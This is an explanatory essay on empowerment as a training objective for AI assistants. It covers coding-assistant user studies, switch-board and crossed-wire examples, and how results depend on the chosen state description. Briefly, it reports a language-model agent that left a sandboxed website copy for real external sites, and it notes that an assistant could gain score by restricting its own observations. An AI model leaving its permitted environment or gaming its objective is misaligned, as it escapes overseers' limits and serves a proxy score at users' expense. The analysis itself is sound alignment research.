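Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the code so far, $\ell^{H}_{n+1}$ is what the programmer writes next, and $\ell^{+}$ is the later text. Predictable text has low uncertainty, so the programmer loses little influence by handing it to the assistant. But hard-to-predict text need not be important. A programmer might name a variable "total" or "result", and under the rule the assistant stops there even though the program would run identically either way. The method therefore avoids mistaking high-influence work for low-influence work, but it doesn't measure how much the programmer's later decisions matter.

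The researchers first tested Empower with a language model playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. The simulated programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, then added a few words of its own code. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of problems after Empower training and 7.0% with the best alternative. The gain depended on which model played the programmer. With a larger model as the programmer and Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the figures were 21.8% and 19.8%, a gap about the size of the statistical error.

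Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One was the Empower assistant, and the other was the same model without the training, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen people (78%) said they would prefer to use Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, which could easily have happened by chance.

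Judging by the editor's logs, people seem to have liked an assistant that interrupted them less and guessed less. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person and the other assistant about 333, and Empower's were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. Those averages imply about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. People's preference for Empower fits the idea of leaving decisions to the programmer, but they may simply prefer fewer, shorter suggestions, and the human study had no comparison that separates the two explanations. The threshold was also looser than the phrase "predictable text" implies, because $\eta$ was 4 in the human study, so a suggestion could have a total probability as low as one in sixteen.

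### What the successful tasks have in common

In each of these tasks, the user needed nearly all the control that the assistant added. In the grid of blocks, Du and colleagues picked the goal at random, which nearly built skill coverage into the experiment, since any cell the assistant opened up might be the one the person wanted. No cell was dangerous, and the assistant could undo a bad move by pushing the block again. A tumbling lander can't land anywhere, so steadying it helps every pilot until touchdown, which is when the objective failed. Programmers need their set-up code written whatever they decide to do next.

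Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measured how closely control and success go together under conditions this favourable. Each situation in their simulation offered eight actions with random odds of producing five outcomes. They scored situations by empowerment and by how likely people were to get the outcome they wanted, then compared the two rankings across 1,000 sets of 50 situations. The average rank correlation was 0.58, meaning the rankings agreed on about four pairs of situations in five, compared with half by chance. More empowerment was a good sign that people could get what they wanted, though ranking by empowerment often put the wrong situation ahead. The researchers stress that they designed the test to favour agreement by making every outcome something a person might want.

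The link is less steady outside such designs. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated the effective empowerment of four language models on copies of real websites and compared it with how well the models did their assigned tasks. Empowerment and task performance rose together on three kinds of site, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, though each correlation rests on only four models. On a shopping site, the two were unrelated. The models could already navigate that site well, and Song and colleagues suspect that reasoning about prices held them back. With all the sites pooled, the correlation fell to 0.39.

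One model, Qwen2.5-32B, had fairly high empowerment on the copy of Reddit but did badly at the tasks. In 40% of its attempts, it left the copy for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Its actions strongly affected which pages it saw, but none of those pages were relevant to the task.

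## Influence over things that no one's goals depend on

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the mismatch behind Qwen2.5-32B's wandering can also determine how an assistant behaves. In their Proposition 2, a robot can either help a person reach any goal on a list or give them control of switches that make no difference to any of those goals. Giving them the switches can score higher on empowerment, with no limit on the margin.

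### The switch board

A person stands in a hub with $N$ rooms leading off it, facing a board of $m$ on-off switches. They want to enter one particular room, and the robot doesn't know which. At each step they can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait. Once they enter a room, they stay there.

The robot has two ways to behave. It can free the board, in which case the switches work but every attempt to enter a room does nothing. Or it can free the doors, in which case the person can enter any room but the switches are stuck. Chance plays no part, so empowerment is again the logarithm of a count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, so two futures differ if they differ at any step up to the horizon $T$. (Counting only final states would lower both scores in the example below, but the board would still come out ahead.)

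With the board free, the person has $m+1$ distinguishable moves at each step. They can flip any one of the $m$ switches or leave the board alone, and pushing at a blocked door has the same result as waiting. Different sequences of moves always produce different histories, because comparing the board before and after a step shows which switch moved. So there are $(m+1)^T$ histories, and

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{board}} = \log_2 (m+1)^T = T\log_2(m+1).$$

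With the doors free, a history depends only on which room the person enters and when. There are $N$ rooms and $T$ possible moments, plus the one history in which the person never goes in, so

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{doors}} = \log_2(NT+1).$$

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work through the case of four rooms, seven switches and three steps.

| | Board free | Doors free |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories | $8^3 = 512$ | $4 \times 3 + 1 = 13$ |
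| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Chance of reaching the room the person wants | 0 | 1 |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would free the board and leave the person stuck in the hub. The doors would have to lead to at least 171 rooms to give the person more empowerment over three steps than the seven useless switches do.

Adding switches raises the board's score but not the doors', so the margin has no upper limit. A longer horizon also widens the margin, because each extra step multiplies the number of board histories by $m+1$ but adds only $N$ door histories, since the person goes through a door once and then has nothing left to decide. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the board scores higher at every horizon if it has more switches than there are rooms. Over longer horizons, it needs fewer switches. With four rooms and five steps, a single switch scores 5 bits and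 the four doors score 4.39.

The construction is artificial, but ordinary goals also ignore many details. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. The world has far more adjustable details than people have goals, and empowerment measures influence over all of them.

### How much depends on the set-up

The failure in this example occurs only because the robot has to choose between freeing the board and freeing the doors. If it could free both, maximising empowerment would lead it to do so, since extra options never lower the count, and the person would reach their room. Real assistants do have limited time, money and screen space, and an assistant that uses them where they add the most bits of empowerment will often use them on things like the switches, which no one's goals depend on.

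Both scores also describe a single moment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a working assistant would add up empowerment over all the states it visits, which could change the result. Here it would make things worse, because a person who walks into the right room has no influence left afterwards, so the doors add nothing more to the total, while a person stuck at the board still has 9 bits over the next three steps and 9 again over the three after that.

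A defender of empowerment could also rightly object that the switches are useless only because the list of goals leaves them out. This is why the result doesn't contradict the theorem linking effective empowerment to average reward. The example has 640 states (five locations times 128 settings of the switches), and skill coverage spreads people's desires evenly over all of them. Someone would then want each setting of the switches, so freeing the board would help people. Proposition 2 applies when people want only a few of the things they could control.

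Ji and colleagues reached much the same conclusion with a different argument. They consider an agent that learns a set of behaviours, is then told what is rewarding, and picks the best behaviour in the set. If rewards vary equally and independently across states, the agent's average reward is at least about half the information, in nats, that its choice of behaviour gives about the future. If rewards vary more in some respects than in others, the guarantee shrinks in proportion to the square root of the smallest variance. It disappears if rewards don't vary at all in even one respect.

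Their extreme case has a starting point and $K$ destinations, each of which the agent can reach with certainty. The information grows without limit as $K$ increases. But they choose the rewards so that all $K$ destinations are always equally good, which makes being able to choose among them worth nothing, however many there are.

### What outcomes disclose about a goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce a quantity that ignores the switches. Suppose an observer thinks the person is equally likely to want any of the $N$ rooms. The observer sees what happens to the person and the board, but not what the person tries to do. *Goal revelation* is the average number of bits this observer learns about the goal:

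$$\mathrm{Rev}(s) = I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s),$$

where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the history. It can't exceed $\log_2 N$, which is 2 bits for four rooms. With the doors free, the person walks into the room they want, and the observer learns all 2 bits. With the board free, the person pushes at a blocked door, nothing happens, and the observer learns nothing. A resourceful person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but that would still disclose only 2 bits, however large the board.

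Revelation can fall short of its maximum for two reasons. First, people with different goals may do the same thing. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, revelation is at most one bit. Second, people may do different things that have the same result, as at the blocked doors.

Goal revelation isn't a measure of success, since it would stay at 2 bits if each door led to the wrong room. Its use here is to show how much of a person's empowerment has anything to do with their goals. The gap between the two splits into two parts:

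$$\mathfrak{E}(s) - \mathrm{Rev}(s) = \underbrace{\mathfrak{E}(s) - I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi \mid s)}_{\text{unused capacity}} + \underbrace{I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi \mid G, s)}_{\text{influence the goal does not explain}}.$$

The quantity $I(\mathbf{A}\to\xi \mid s)$ is the information the person's actual actions carry into the history. The arrow means this information is counted step by step, from each action to what follows it. *Unused capacity* is influence the person could have had but didn't exercise. The other part, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call *goal-blind influence*, comes from randomness in how the person acts once their goal is settled.

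With the doors free, a person who goes straight to their room uses 2 of the 3.70 available bits. The other 1.70 are unused capacity, which the person could have used only by varying when they went in. If they enter the right room at a random one of the three steps, they get the same room, but 1.58 of those bits become goal-blind influence and only 0.12 are unused. With the board free and the person pushing at a door, all 9 bits are unused capacity.

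A person can leave capacity unused without doing anything wrong. Someone who might have any of $N$ goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits to pursue whichever one they have, however much capacity their surroundings offer. But an assistant maximising empowerment is rewarded for every unused bit too.

### Random situations without a switch board

The simulation that compared empowerment with people's chances of success also compared empowerment with goal revelation. In 57.8% of its 1,000 environments, each with 50 random states, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation.

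Agreement at this level is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they call it close to a coin flip, because picking one of 50 states at random would match the best one only 2% of the time. The misses also tended to be small, since the state with the most revelation ranked on average at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. Across all the states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and revelation 0.497, so about 85% of the capacity carried information about the goal.

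These figures come from a setting that favours agreement. It had nothing like the switch board, because each of the five outcomes was a goal someone might have. Every outcome was labelled correctly, so anyone who got the outcome they aimed for had succeeded. The simulated people always took the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted, which rules out goal-blind influence.

Only unused capacity remained. The empowerment calculation can favour the actions with the most reliable results and ignore the rest, but goal revelation has to average over all five goals, including those that no action reliably achieves. That difference alone changed the top-ranked state in 42% of environments.

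Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The rank correlation between empowerment and revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that adding outcomes nobody wants can reduce the agreement to zero. Users of real assistants can change many things they don't care about, so the 57.8% is closer to a best case than to an estimate for those assistants. How often such an assistant would choose the board is still unknown, because Proposition 2 proves only that it can happen.

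### Counting only what people actually do

The main reply is to use effective empowerment, which counts the information in people's actual behaviour and leaves out what they could have done. On the switch board, it works as Myers and colleagues hoped. Someone who wants the second room pushes at the second door whether or not it opens, and never touches the switches. Averaged over the four goals, effective empowerment is 0 bits with the board free and 2 bits with the doors free, so an assistant maximising it would open the doors.

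The assistant has a reason to open the door only because the score averages over goals. If it only meets one person who always wants the same room, both options score zero.

The result also depends on the person having no idle habits. Suppose that someone who finds the doors blocked flips one of the seven switches at random and then gives up. That flip produces $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits of influence, more than the 2 bits from walking into the right room, and all of it is goal-blind. The switch stays flipped, so a longer horizon doesn't reduce the score. An assistant maximising effective empowerment would now keep the doors shut because of how the person behaves when frustrated.

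The theorem's model of people produces this kind of fiddling. With every door blocked, all twelve actions (four doors, seven switches and waiting) are equally useless, so a Boltzmann-rational person picks among them at random, however rational they are. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the later moment is ten steps ahead on average. Effective empowerment is then about 3.5 bits with the board free, and 2 bits with the doors free for a person rational enough to go straight to their room.

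At $\gamma = 0.99$ the order reverses, with about 1.5 bits for the board and 2 for the doors. Later flips undo earlier ones, so constant flipping has little effect on the distant future, while a person who has entered a room is still there. This fits the theorem, which holds only when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. A long horizon can therefore screen out random behaviour that undoes its own effects, but not random behaviour whose effects last, such as the single flip.

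In a simulated kitchen in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that it was maximising the impact of the cook's action. This is good assistance if the cook had a reason to start a new pot, but the assistant would score just as well on effective empowerment if the cook had chosen the pot at random.

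Effective empowerment corrects the original measure's worst flaw, which was counting control that nobody exercises. But it still can't distinguish a choice that matters to the person from one they made idly if both have the same effect.

### The curtain and the bird

Researchers in reinforcement learning, who train machines by rewarding success at a task, have worked for years on a closely related problem. Their machines often learn from video in which most of what is shown is irrelevant to the task. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) sorts the contents of a scene into four kinds, using the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The curtain responds to the person and affects the light. The weather affects the light but doesn't respond to the person. A plane in the distance does neither. A nearby bird takes fright when the curtain moves, so the person controls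 it, but it doesn't affect the light.

Like the switch board, the bird is something a person can affect but gains nothing by affecting. Wang and colleagues taught their system to ignore such things by fitting a model in which one part of the scene may respond to everything else but affects neither the reward nor the rest of the scene. The system then plans using as little of the rest as it can. It needs a record of the rewards to do this, because the video alone doesn't distinguish the bird from the curtain.

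Wang and colleagues held that a machine needs only what is both controllable and relevant to reward. In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization* (2023), Liu, Huang and colleagues objected that a driver should take the weather and other cars into account despite having no control over them. They agreed that a machine can ignore what is controllable but irrelevant to reward, such as the music playing in the car. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine can recover all four kinds of information (controllable or not, relevant to reward or not) from its observations, actions and rewards.

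Some recent methods learn without rewards, and they have the same limit as empowerment. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) takes a model that predicts what will happen after each possible action and subtracts the average prediction over all the actions. This removes anything that would have happened regardless, such as the plane and the weather. The bird remains because it reacts to what the person does. Li and colleagues tested their method on distractions that follow the agent's actions and found that it did not filter them out. The method in *CF-JEPA* (2026) also learns without rewards, and it keeps everything the agent can control.

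Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, went back to using rewards. They retrained a large video model that already predicted the results of actions so that it represented the four kinds of content separately. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, this raised the average from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, and from 0.246 to 0.307 on six altered versions of those tasks, with a new background, object or maze layout. Jha and colleagues had reward labels for all 200 tasks in the training data, which is the kind of information an empowerment-based assistant is meant to do without. Even so, in four new environments neither the original nor the retrained model did meaningfully better than random actions.

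## How the choice of what counts as a future changes the answer

The seven useless switches score 9 bits because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues treat two futures as different whenever any switch is in a different position at any step. They could instead have treated futures as different only when the person ends up in a different room. The formula for empowerment works with either choice and doesn't determine which to use. Whoever applies it has to supply a *state description*, which specifies the variables, and the level of detail, used to decide whether two futures are different.

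### Merging futures can never raise the score

Suppose a person can set a heater to any tenth of a degree from 15.0 to 24.9. Counting each tenth as a separate future gives 100 futures, or 6.64 bits under the log-count rule. Dropping the decimal gives 10 futures, or 3.32 bits, even though the person's control over the heater is the same.

When chance plays no part, merging futures can't increase their number. To prove the general case, let $S$ be the detailed future and $Z$ the coarse version, obtained from $S$ by ignoring some detail. Fix any way the person might choose their actions $A$.

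1. Since $S$ already determines $Z$, knowing both reveals exactly as much about the action as knowing $S$ alone, so $I(A;S) = I(A;S,Z)$.
2. An observer could learn $Z$ first and the remaining detail afterwards, so $I(A;S,Z) = I(A;Z) + I(A;S \mid Z)$.
3. The last term can't be negative, so $I(A;Z) \le I(A;S)$.
4. This holds for every way of choosing actions, including the one that gives the coarse description its highest score. The detailed description scores at least as much with those same actions, and its own maximum may be higher still.

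The proof also shows that splitting futures can't lower the score. Splitting raises it whenever the new detail reveals more about the actions that were best for the coarse description. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) shows that, in worlds without chance, counting what an agent observes gives the same score as counting the underlying states if and only if no two reachable states look alike to the agent.

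### The switch board under three descriptions

The board again has four rooms, seven switches and three steps. We can first count futures only by the room the person ends up in. With the board free, the person always ends up in no room, so there is one future. With the doors free, they can end up in any of the four rooms or in none, so there are five.

If a future is the complete final state, three moves can change at most three switches, so the board can end in $1 + 7 + 21 + 35 = 64$ arrangements. The doors still give five futures, because the switches are stuck. If a future is the whole path, the scores are the original 9 bits for the board and 3.70 bits for the doors.

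| What counts as a future | Board free | Doors free |
|---|---|---|
| The room reached | $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits | $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits |
| The full final state | $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits | $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits |
| The whole path | $\log_2 512 = 9$ bits | $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits |

Each description adds detail to the one above it, so the values in neither column decrease, as the proof requires. But one column can still rise faster than the other. A robot that maximises empowerment therefore opens the doors under the first description but leaves the person stuck in the hub under the other two, even though the rooms, the switches and the person are the same in all three.

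Describing three of the seven switches is enough for the reversal. If the description covers the final room and two switches, the board scores 2 bits and the doors still score higher. Adding a third switch raises the board's score to 3 bits, above the doors' score.

The first description gives the right answer, but to choose it, a designer has to know that people want to reach rooms and don't care how the switches are set. The objective was supposed to work without knowledge of people's goals, but it depends on the designer building that knowledge into the state description.

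Effective empowerment is less affected by this problem. For someone who never touches a switch, it favours the doors under all three descriptions. For someone who flips a random switch in frustration, it favours the doors under the first description but the board under the two finer ones.

The theorem that links effective empowerment to average reward also depends on how the states are described, because it assumes that people's desires spread evenly over them. If the garden is one of four places, it gets a quarter of the desire on average. If we instead count the garden as ten flower beds, its share rises to ten thirteenths, even though nobody's wishes have changed.

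### How finely to measure

Many things a person controls, such as position or temperature, vary continuously, so a perfectly exact description would distinguish infinitely many futures. Researchers avoid an infinite score by adding a little random blur to the result. *C-STEP* (2026), which concerns the safe training of mobile robots, derives the effect for a single quantity whose blur has standard deviation $\varepsilon$:

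$$\mathcal{C} = \max_{p(a)} h(S') - \ln\!\big(\varepsilon\sqrt{2\pi e}\big).$$

Here $h$ is the continuous counterpart of entropy. Halving the blur adds one bit to the score of every state. Since the last term is the same everywhere, the highest-scoring state doesn't change. The size of the blur therefore doesn't matter for an assistant that only compares states, as long as the blur is small and uniform.

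When options have different numbers of controls, the measurement step can change which one ranks higher. Suppose an assistant can give someone either one lamp on a 16-metre rail or two lamps on separate 2-metre rails. Measured to the nearest metre, the long rail has about 16 positions (4 bits) and the two short rails have $2 \times 2 = 4$ combinations (2 bits). Measured in steps of 12.5 centimetres, the long rail has 128 positions (7 bits) and the short rails have $16 \times 16 = 256$ combinations (8 bits). Each halving of the step adds one bit for the single lamp and two for the pair, so finer measurement raises the score of many small controls more than that of one large control.

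### How far ahead to look

Choosing what counts as a future includes choosing the horizon, which is the time at which futures have to differ. Suppose a person is in a hall, and their assistant can unlock either six cupboards or the front door. The cupboards lead nowhere else. The front door leads to a street, and 20 shops are one step beyond the street. The person can also stay put or turn back.

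| Horizon | Cupboards unlocked | Front door unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 7 places, 2.81 bits | 2 places, 1 bit |
| Two steps | 7 places, 2.81 bits | 22 places, 4.46 bits |

An assistant that looks one step ahead unlocks the cupboards, while one that looks two steps ahead unlocks the front door instead. Looking two steps ahead is better if the person wants to go shopping, but worse if they need a coat from the cupboards.

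Looking further ahead can also reduce a person's measured influence to zero. Someone choosing among four films has 2 bits of influence over what is on the screen an hour later, but none a month later unless the description of the future includes what they remember. Treating the future as the whole sequence of states avoids this, because a longer sequence contains the shorter one, but it also counts influence over every passing detail.

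The second horizon is how far ahead the assistant plans. In one test in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, an assistant that took whichever action was most empowering at that moment did far worse than one that planned for the person's later empowerment. Heitzig and Potham set the two horizons separately, using one discount for goals that take a person a long time to reach and another for power that the person will have only later. Choosing either discount means deciding how much a person's future should count relative to their present.

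### What existing systems count

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) put a simulated agent in a Minecraft-like world of blocks that it could rearrange. Its score counted only the positions where it could end up, not the arrangements of blocks it could make. Blocks therefore mattered only as steps or obstacles, and the agent gained nothing from moving them unless this changed where it could go.

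Du and colleagues, by contrast, counted the final positions of the blocks in their grid as well as the person's. The simulated person can't push blocks, so any variety in the blocks' positions comes from the assistant, but it would count as the person's. A loose block that could end up in any of four cells might add up to 2 bits without letting the person reach anywhere new. This did no visible harm in the trials, since everyone reached their goal.

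Du and colleagues also ran the same trials with a rougher score, the spread (variance) of the final positions. The person's average walk grew from 5.24 steps to 8.79 from a corner start and from 4.8 to 6.71 from a centre start. One of the 100 people in the corner trials never reached the goal. Du and colleagues explain that this score sometimes led the assistant to block the goal.

Measuring the spread of a person's options can give the opposite ranking to counting them. If a person can reach only the two ends of a 10-metre corridor, the variance is 25 square metres and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach eleven evenly spaced points, including both ends, the variance drops to 10 square metres and the empowerment rises to 3.46 bits.

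Variance also depends on units. Converting metres to centimetres leaves the number of bits unchanged, since the states are the same, but multiplies the variance by 10,000. In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues added the variance of the craft's final position to the reward for landing. If the game had reported positions in units a hundred times smaller, their chosen weight of 0.001 would have acted like a weight of 10, the highest they tried, and too much weight made the copilot hover.

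Sampling also affects which futures get counted, often without anyone intending it. Large worlds have too many action sequences to check, so Salge and colleagues estimated the number of futures from a random sample of sequences. If random actions reach each of ten futures equally often, their formula implies that 100 samples will almost certainly find all ten. But if nine of the ten each come up only 1% of the time, 100 samples will find about 6.7 on average. Sampling is most likely to miss futures that require a precise series of actions, which may include the ones a skilled person values most.

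Myers and colleagues trained a network to turn each future state into a list of numbers, rather than writing a list of variables for their assistant to count. The network learned to do this by picking out the state that followed an action from among other states. The assistant's reward depends on a future only through those numbers, so two futures with the same numbers count as one.

The states in their method also include the robot. On the switch board, a robot that could see which door the person pushed might leave it shut and stand beside it. The robot's position would then reveal the person's choice, so standing there would earn about as many bits as opening the door. Myers and colleagues warn of a related problem, that an assistant that can restrict what it observes might earn a high score without helping anyone.

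### Who decides which variables matter

The simplest method is for the designer to list what counts. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer supplies a matrix $C$ that turns the full future state $X$ into the part that counts, $Y = CX$. The designer also sets how much noise to add, which determines how small a difference in each part counts. Both choices depend on what the designer thinks is worth controlling. If the list for a wheelchair's assistant contains only the user's location, the assistant will value the user's access to every room in the house but not their ability to phone a friend. It could sacrifice that ability for a slightly larger choice of rooms.

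Counting only what the person will perceive, as Salge and colleagues do for an agent in their survey, assumes that nothing matters to a person unless they will notice it, even though it seems to take the decision away from the designer. Control over who reads their medical records or what happens to their children after their death would count for nothing. The method also keeps useless detail. The board still has its 6 or 9 bits because a person can see the switches.

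The answer also depends on what the person knows at the start. Salge and colleagues describe an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions. It has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is, and none if it has no idea, because it can't predict which cell any move will lead to. An assistant that calculates the score from its own knowledge will therefore count options people don't know they have, such as a door they don't know is unlocked.

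When features are learned, the training data determines which differences between futures count. A network trained on images tends to represent whatever changes the picture most, so it may leave out a small warning light. Nobody has to state that the light is unimportant, which makes that judgement hard to find and dispute.

Heitzig and Potham would start from goals instead of variables. They suggest drawing a wide range of possible goals from language models and from statistics about what people generally want, so that the assistant needs no data about the user's own aims. This approach rests on the judgement that common goals belong on the list, but the list may leave out what a person with a rare illness or an unusual faith most needs.

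The answer also depends on how the list divides up goals. Suppose it has eight entries for different drinks at a café and one for seeing a doctor. Counting the goals within reach gives 3 bits for unlocking the café and 0 for unlocking the clinic. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest removing the separate list by treating every possible state of the world as a goal. But if the model of the world distinguishes eight drinks and only one kind of medical visit, unlocking the café still scores higher. They say independent critics should test the model's level of detail and the choice of goals, among other things.

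### Does every measure need a filter?

A defender of empowerment can reply that no useful measure of control could count every difference between futures, since each step a person takes moves countless molecules of air. Goal inference also needs a filter, which is its list of candidate goals, and Du and colleagues found that it performs worse when that list is wrong.

This reply is right that needing a filter isn't a defect specific to empowerment. A designer can also leave out air molecules without knowing whether a particular person wants the kitchen or the garden.

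Goal inference and empowerment maximisation still respond differently to useless entries. In goal inference, extra candidate goals make the true goal harder to identify, but the assistant gains nothing by serving a goal it thinks the person doesn't have. An assistant that maximises empowerment gains from every extra variable the person can control, whether or not the person wants to control it.

A designer can at least find out how much the filter matters by scoring the same choice under several reasonable descriptions. Clearing a blocked hallway would probably score higher than the alternative under most of them. On the switch board, opening the doors scores higher if the description covers the final room and at most two switches, and lower if it covers three or more, so someone has to decide whether the third switch matters to anyone.

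## Controls that respond but deliver the wrong result

Even with a perfect state description, empowerment doesn't measure whether users get the result they want. Suppose futures differ only in which of two doors opens, and the user cares about nothing else. The button marked "kitchen" opens the kitchen door and the button marked "garden" opens the garden door, so the user has 1 bit of empowerment. An electrician then crosses the wires, so each button opens the other door. A user who trusts the labels now goes to the wrong place every time but still has 1 bit of empowerment.

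This happens because mutual information measures how well actions predict outcomes, and crossed wires are as predictable as straight ones.

### Why a swap leaves the score unchanged

Let $p(s \mid a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to outcome $s$. Now replace each outcome $s$ with an outcome $\sigma(s)$, where no two outcomes share a replacement. The new probabilities are $q(\sigma(s) \mid a) = p(s \mid a)$.

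1. Fix any way of choosing actions. Averaged over those actions, $\sigma(s)$ is now exactly as likely as $s$ was before.
2. Entropy depends on the list of probabilities and not on which outcome each one belongs to. The list is the same, so $H(S)$ is the same.
3. The same argument applies to each action separately, so $H(S \mid A)$ is the same too.
4. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it doesn't change. Since this holds for every way of choosing actions, the maximum doesn't change either.

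Four buttons can be wired to four doors in 24 ways. One wiring is right for everybody and nine are wrong for everybody. All 24 give 2 bits of empowerment, so an assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to prefer the right one.

Early research on empowerment did not need to address this problem, because an agent that calculates its own empowerment has a model of what its actions do and can use miswired controls as easily as correctly wired ones. When an assistant calculates a person's empowerment, the assistant has that model but the person may not.

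### The same score with 90% success and with none

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this for people pursuing goals (Proposition 3). Goal revelation is the number of bits an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose all goals are equally likely, and a fault in the interface gives each person the results that somebody with a different goal used to get. The observer still sees the same results just as often, and each still points to a single goal, so goal revelation stays the same. But if pursuing one goal never achieved another before the fault, everyone's chance of success falls to zero.

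Their example has two goals, which could be the kitchen and the garden. With the working interface, the door people want opens nine times in ten, and otherwise neither door opens. An observer who sees a door open learns 1 bit, and one who sees neither open learns 0, so the average is 0.9 bits. The faulty interface swaps the doors.

| Interface | Goal revelation | Success for people who want the kitchen | Success for people who want the garden |
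|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 bits | 90% | 90% |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | 0% | 0% |

Effective empowerment does not separate the two rows either. When people follow a fixed plan for each goal, the information their actions carry into the future equals goal revelation, so it is 0.9 bits in both rows. On the switch board, effective empowerment gave the right answer because pushing at a blocked door had no result. With the swapped interface, every push that would have opened the right door opens the wrong one, which still counts as influence. Only a measure that compares results with the goal pursued, as attainment does, separates the two rows.

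### Scrambled keys

Engineers who build controls for people have met the same problem. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train an interface to turn raw signals, such as hand gestures, into actions without knowing the user's task or asking for feedback. One option was to reward the interface for the user's influence over the next state. They pointed out that scrambling a keyboard's keys would leave this reward unchanged, so all of the roughly $4 \times 10^{26}$ layouts of 26 letters would get the same score.

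Their solution relies on how people behave. They assume that people give noisier commands through unintuitive controls, because they get confused, guess under time pressure or try one command after another. So they added a second term, the information that the current state carries about the user's command. If $x$ is the command, $s$ the state before it and $s'$ the state after it, then

$$I(s;x) + I(x;s' \mid s) = H(x) - H(x \mid s,s').$$

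The total is high when users give a wide range of commands and you can tell which command they gave from the states before and after it. The range matters because an interface could otherwise score well by frustrating users until they gave the same command every time.

This formula also has no term for whether the result is right, so a scrambled interface would score the same as a good one if people used both equally steadily.

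The formula also doesn't fix the example that prompted it. Each key on a keyboard types one letter, so the user's keypress can be inferred from the text before and after it. The last term is then zero, and the score equals $H(x)$, the variety of keys pressed. Confused typing can even raise the score, because random typing gives $\log_2 26 \approx 4.7$ bits per letter, while English gives a little over 4 because it uses its letters unevenly. The formula penalises noise only where the command can't be inferred from the result, for example because several commands have the same effect.

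Reddy and colleagues first tested the score on 540,000 steps of data from earlier studies, in which people typed by eye gaze, steered a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. The score's rank correlation with how well users did averaged 0.43. In all five datasets, users did best with the interface that had the highest average score. But those studies compared ordinary interfaces with ones that learned to help, so they provide little evidence about scrambled controls.

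One set of Lunar Lander data at first showed a strong negative correlation. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it over the rest of the game. When the researchers measured influence over the final state instead, the correlation became positive. They say the method's main limitation is that somebody has to know how soon users want their commands to take effect.

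A study with 12 people came closer to testing scrambled controls. Participants used a mouse to steer a cursor from the centre of the screen to a target, while the interface rotated the direction of their movements by some angle. Each person tried five random angles for ten rounds each. They also used an interface that changed its angle every ten rounds to raise the score, for up to 300 rounds. The score tracked performance closely (a rank correlation of 0.87), and people reached targets much faster with the trained interface than with random angles. Their ratings of how much they felt in control rose from 4.08 to 4.92 out of 7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

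The training tended to end at either zero degrees, an ordinary mouse, or 180 degrees, a mouse that moves the cursor in exactly the opposite direction. Participants found both easier than 90 degrees, and one said they handled the reversed mouse by imagining the opposite of the usual movement. So the method found controls that people could use consistently, whether or not the controls did what people would first expect.

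### When people can learn the wrong mapping

An obvious reply to Proposition 3 is that people learn, and the reversed mouse supports it. The earlier pair of buttons that work nine times in ten is worth 0.53 bits, while a pair that always opens the wrong door is worth 1 bit. With the first pair, someone who knows about the reversal and someone who trusts the labels both succeed 90% of the time. With the second, the person who knows about the reversal always succeeds, so the scores rank the pairs correctly for them, but the person who trusts the labels never succeeds. An assistant maximising empowerment would give both people the reversed buttons.

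Empowerment is therefore a better guide to what people can achieve once they know what their actions do. In the cursor study, people improved over ten rounds even with a random angle, though they learned more slowly and finished with worse performance than with an angle chosen by training. Several said they used the first round or two to work out the angle.

Learning to use altered controls takes effort. *De novo learning versus adaptation of continuous control* distinguishes among adjusting an existing skill, deliberately aiming somewhere else, and building a new skill. Deliberate re-aiming is slow and mentally demanding, and earlier studies suggest that mirror-reversed controls may require a new skill. *Distinct learning, retention, and generalization patterns in de novo learning* confirmed, in studies of 32 and 63 people, that learning a new skill differs from adapting an old one. Even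 when people can learn a reversed control, the empowerment score leaves out the time and effort they spend learning it.

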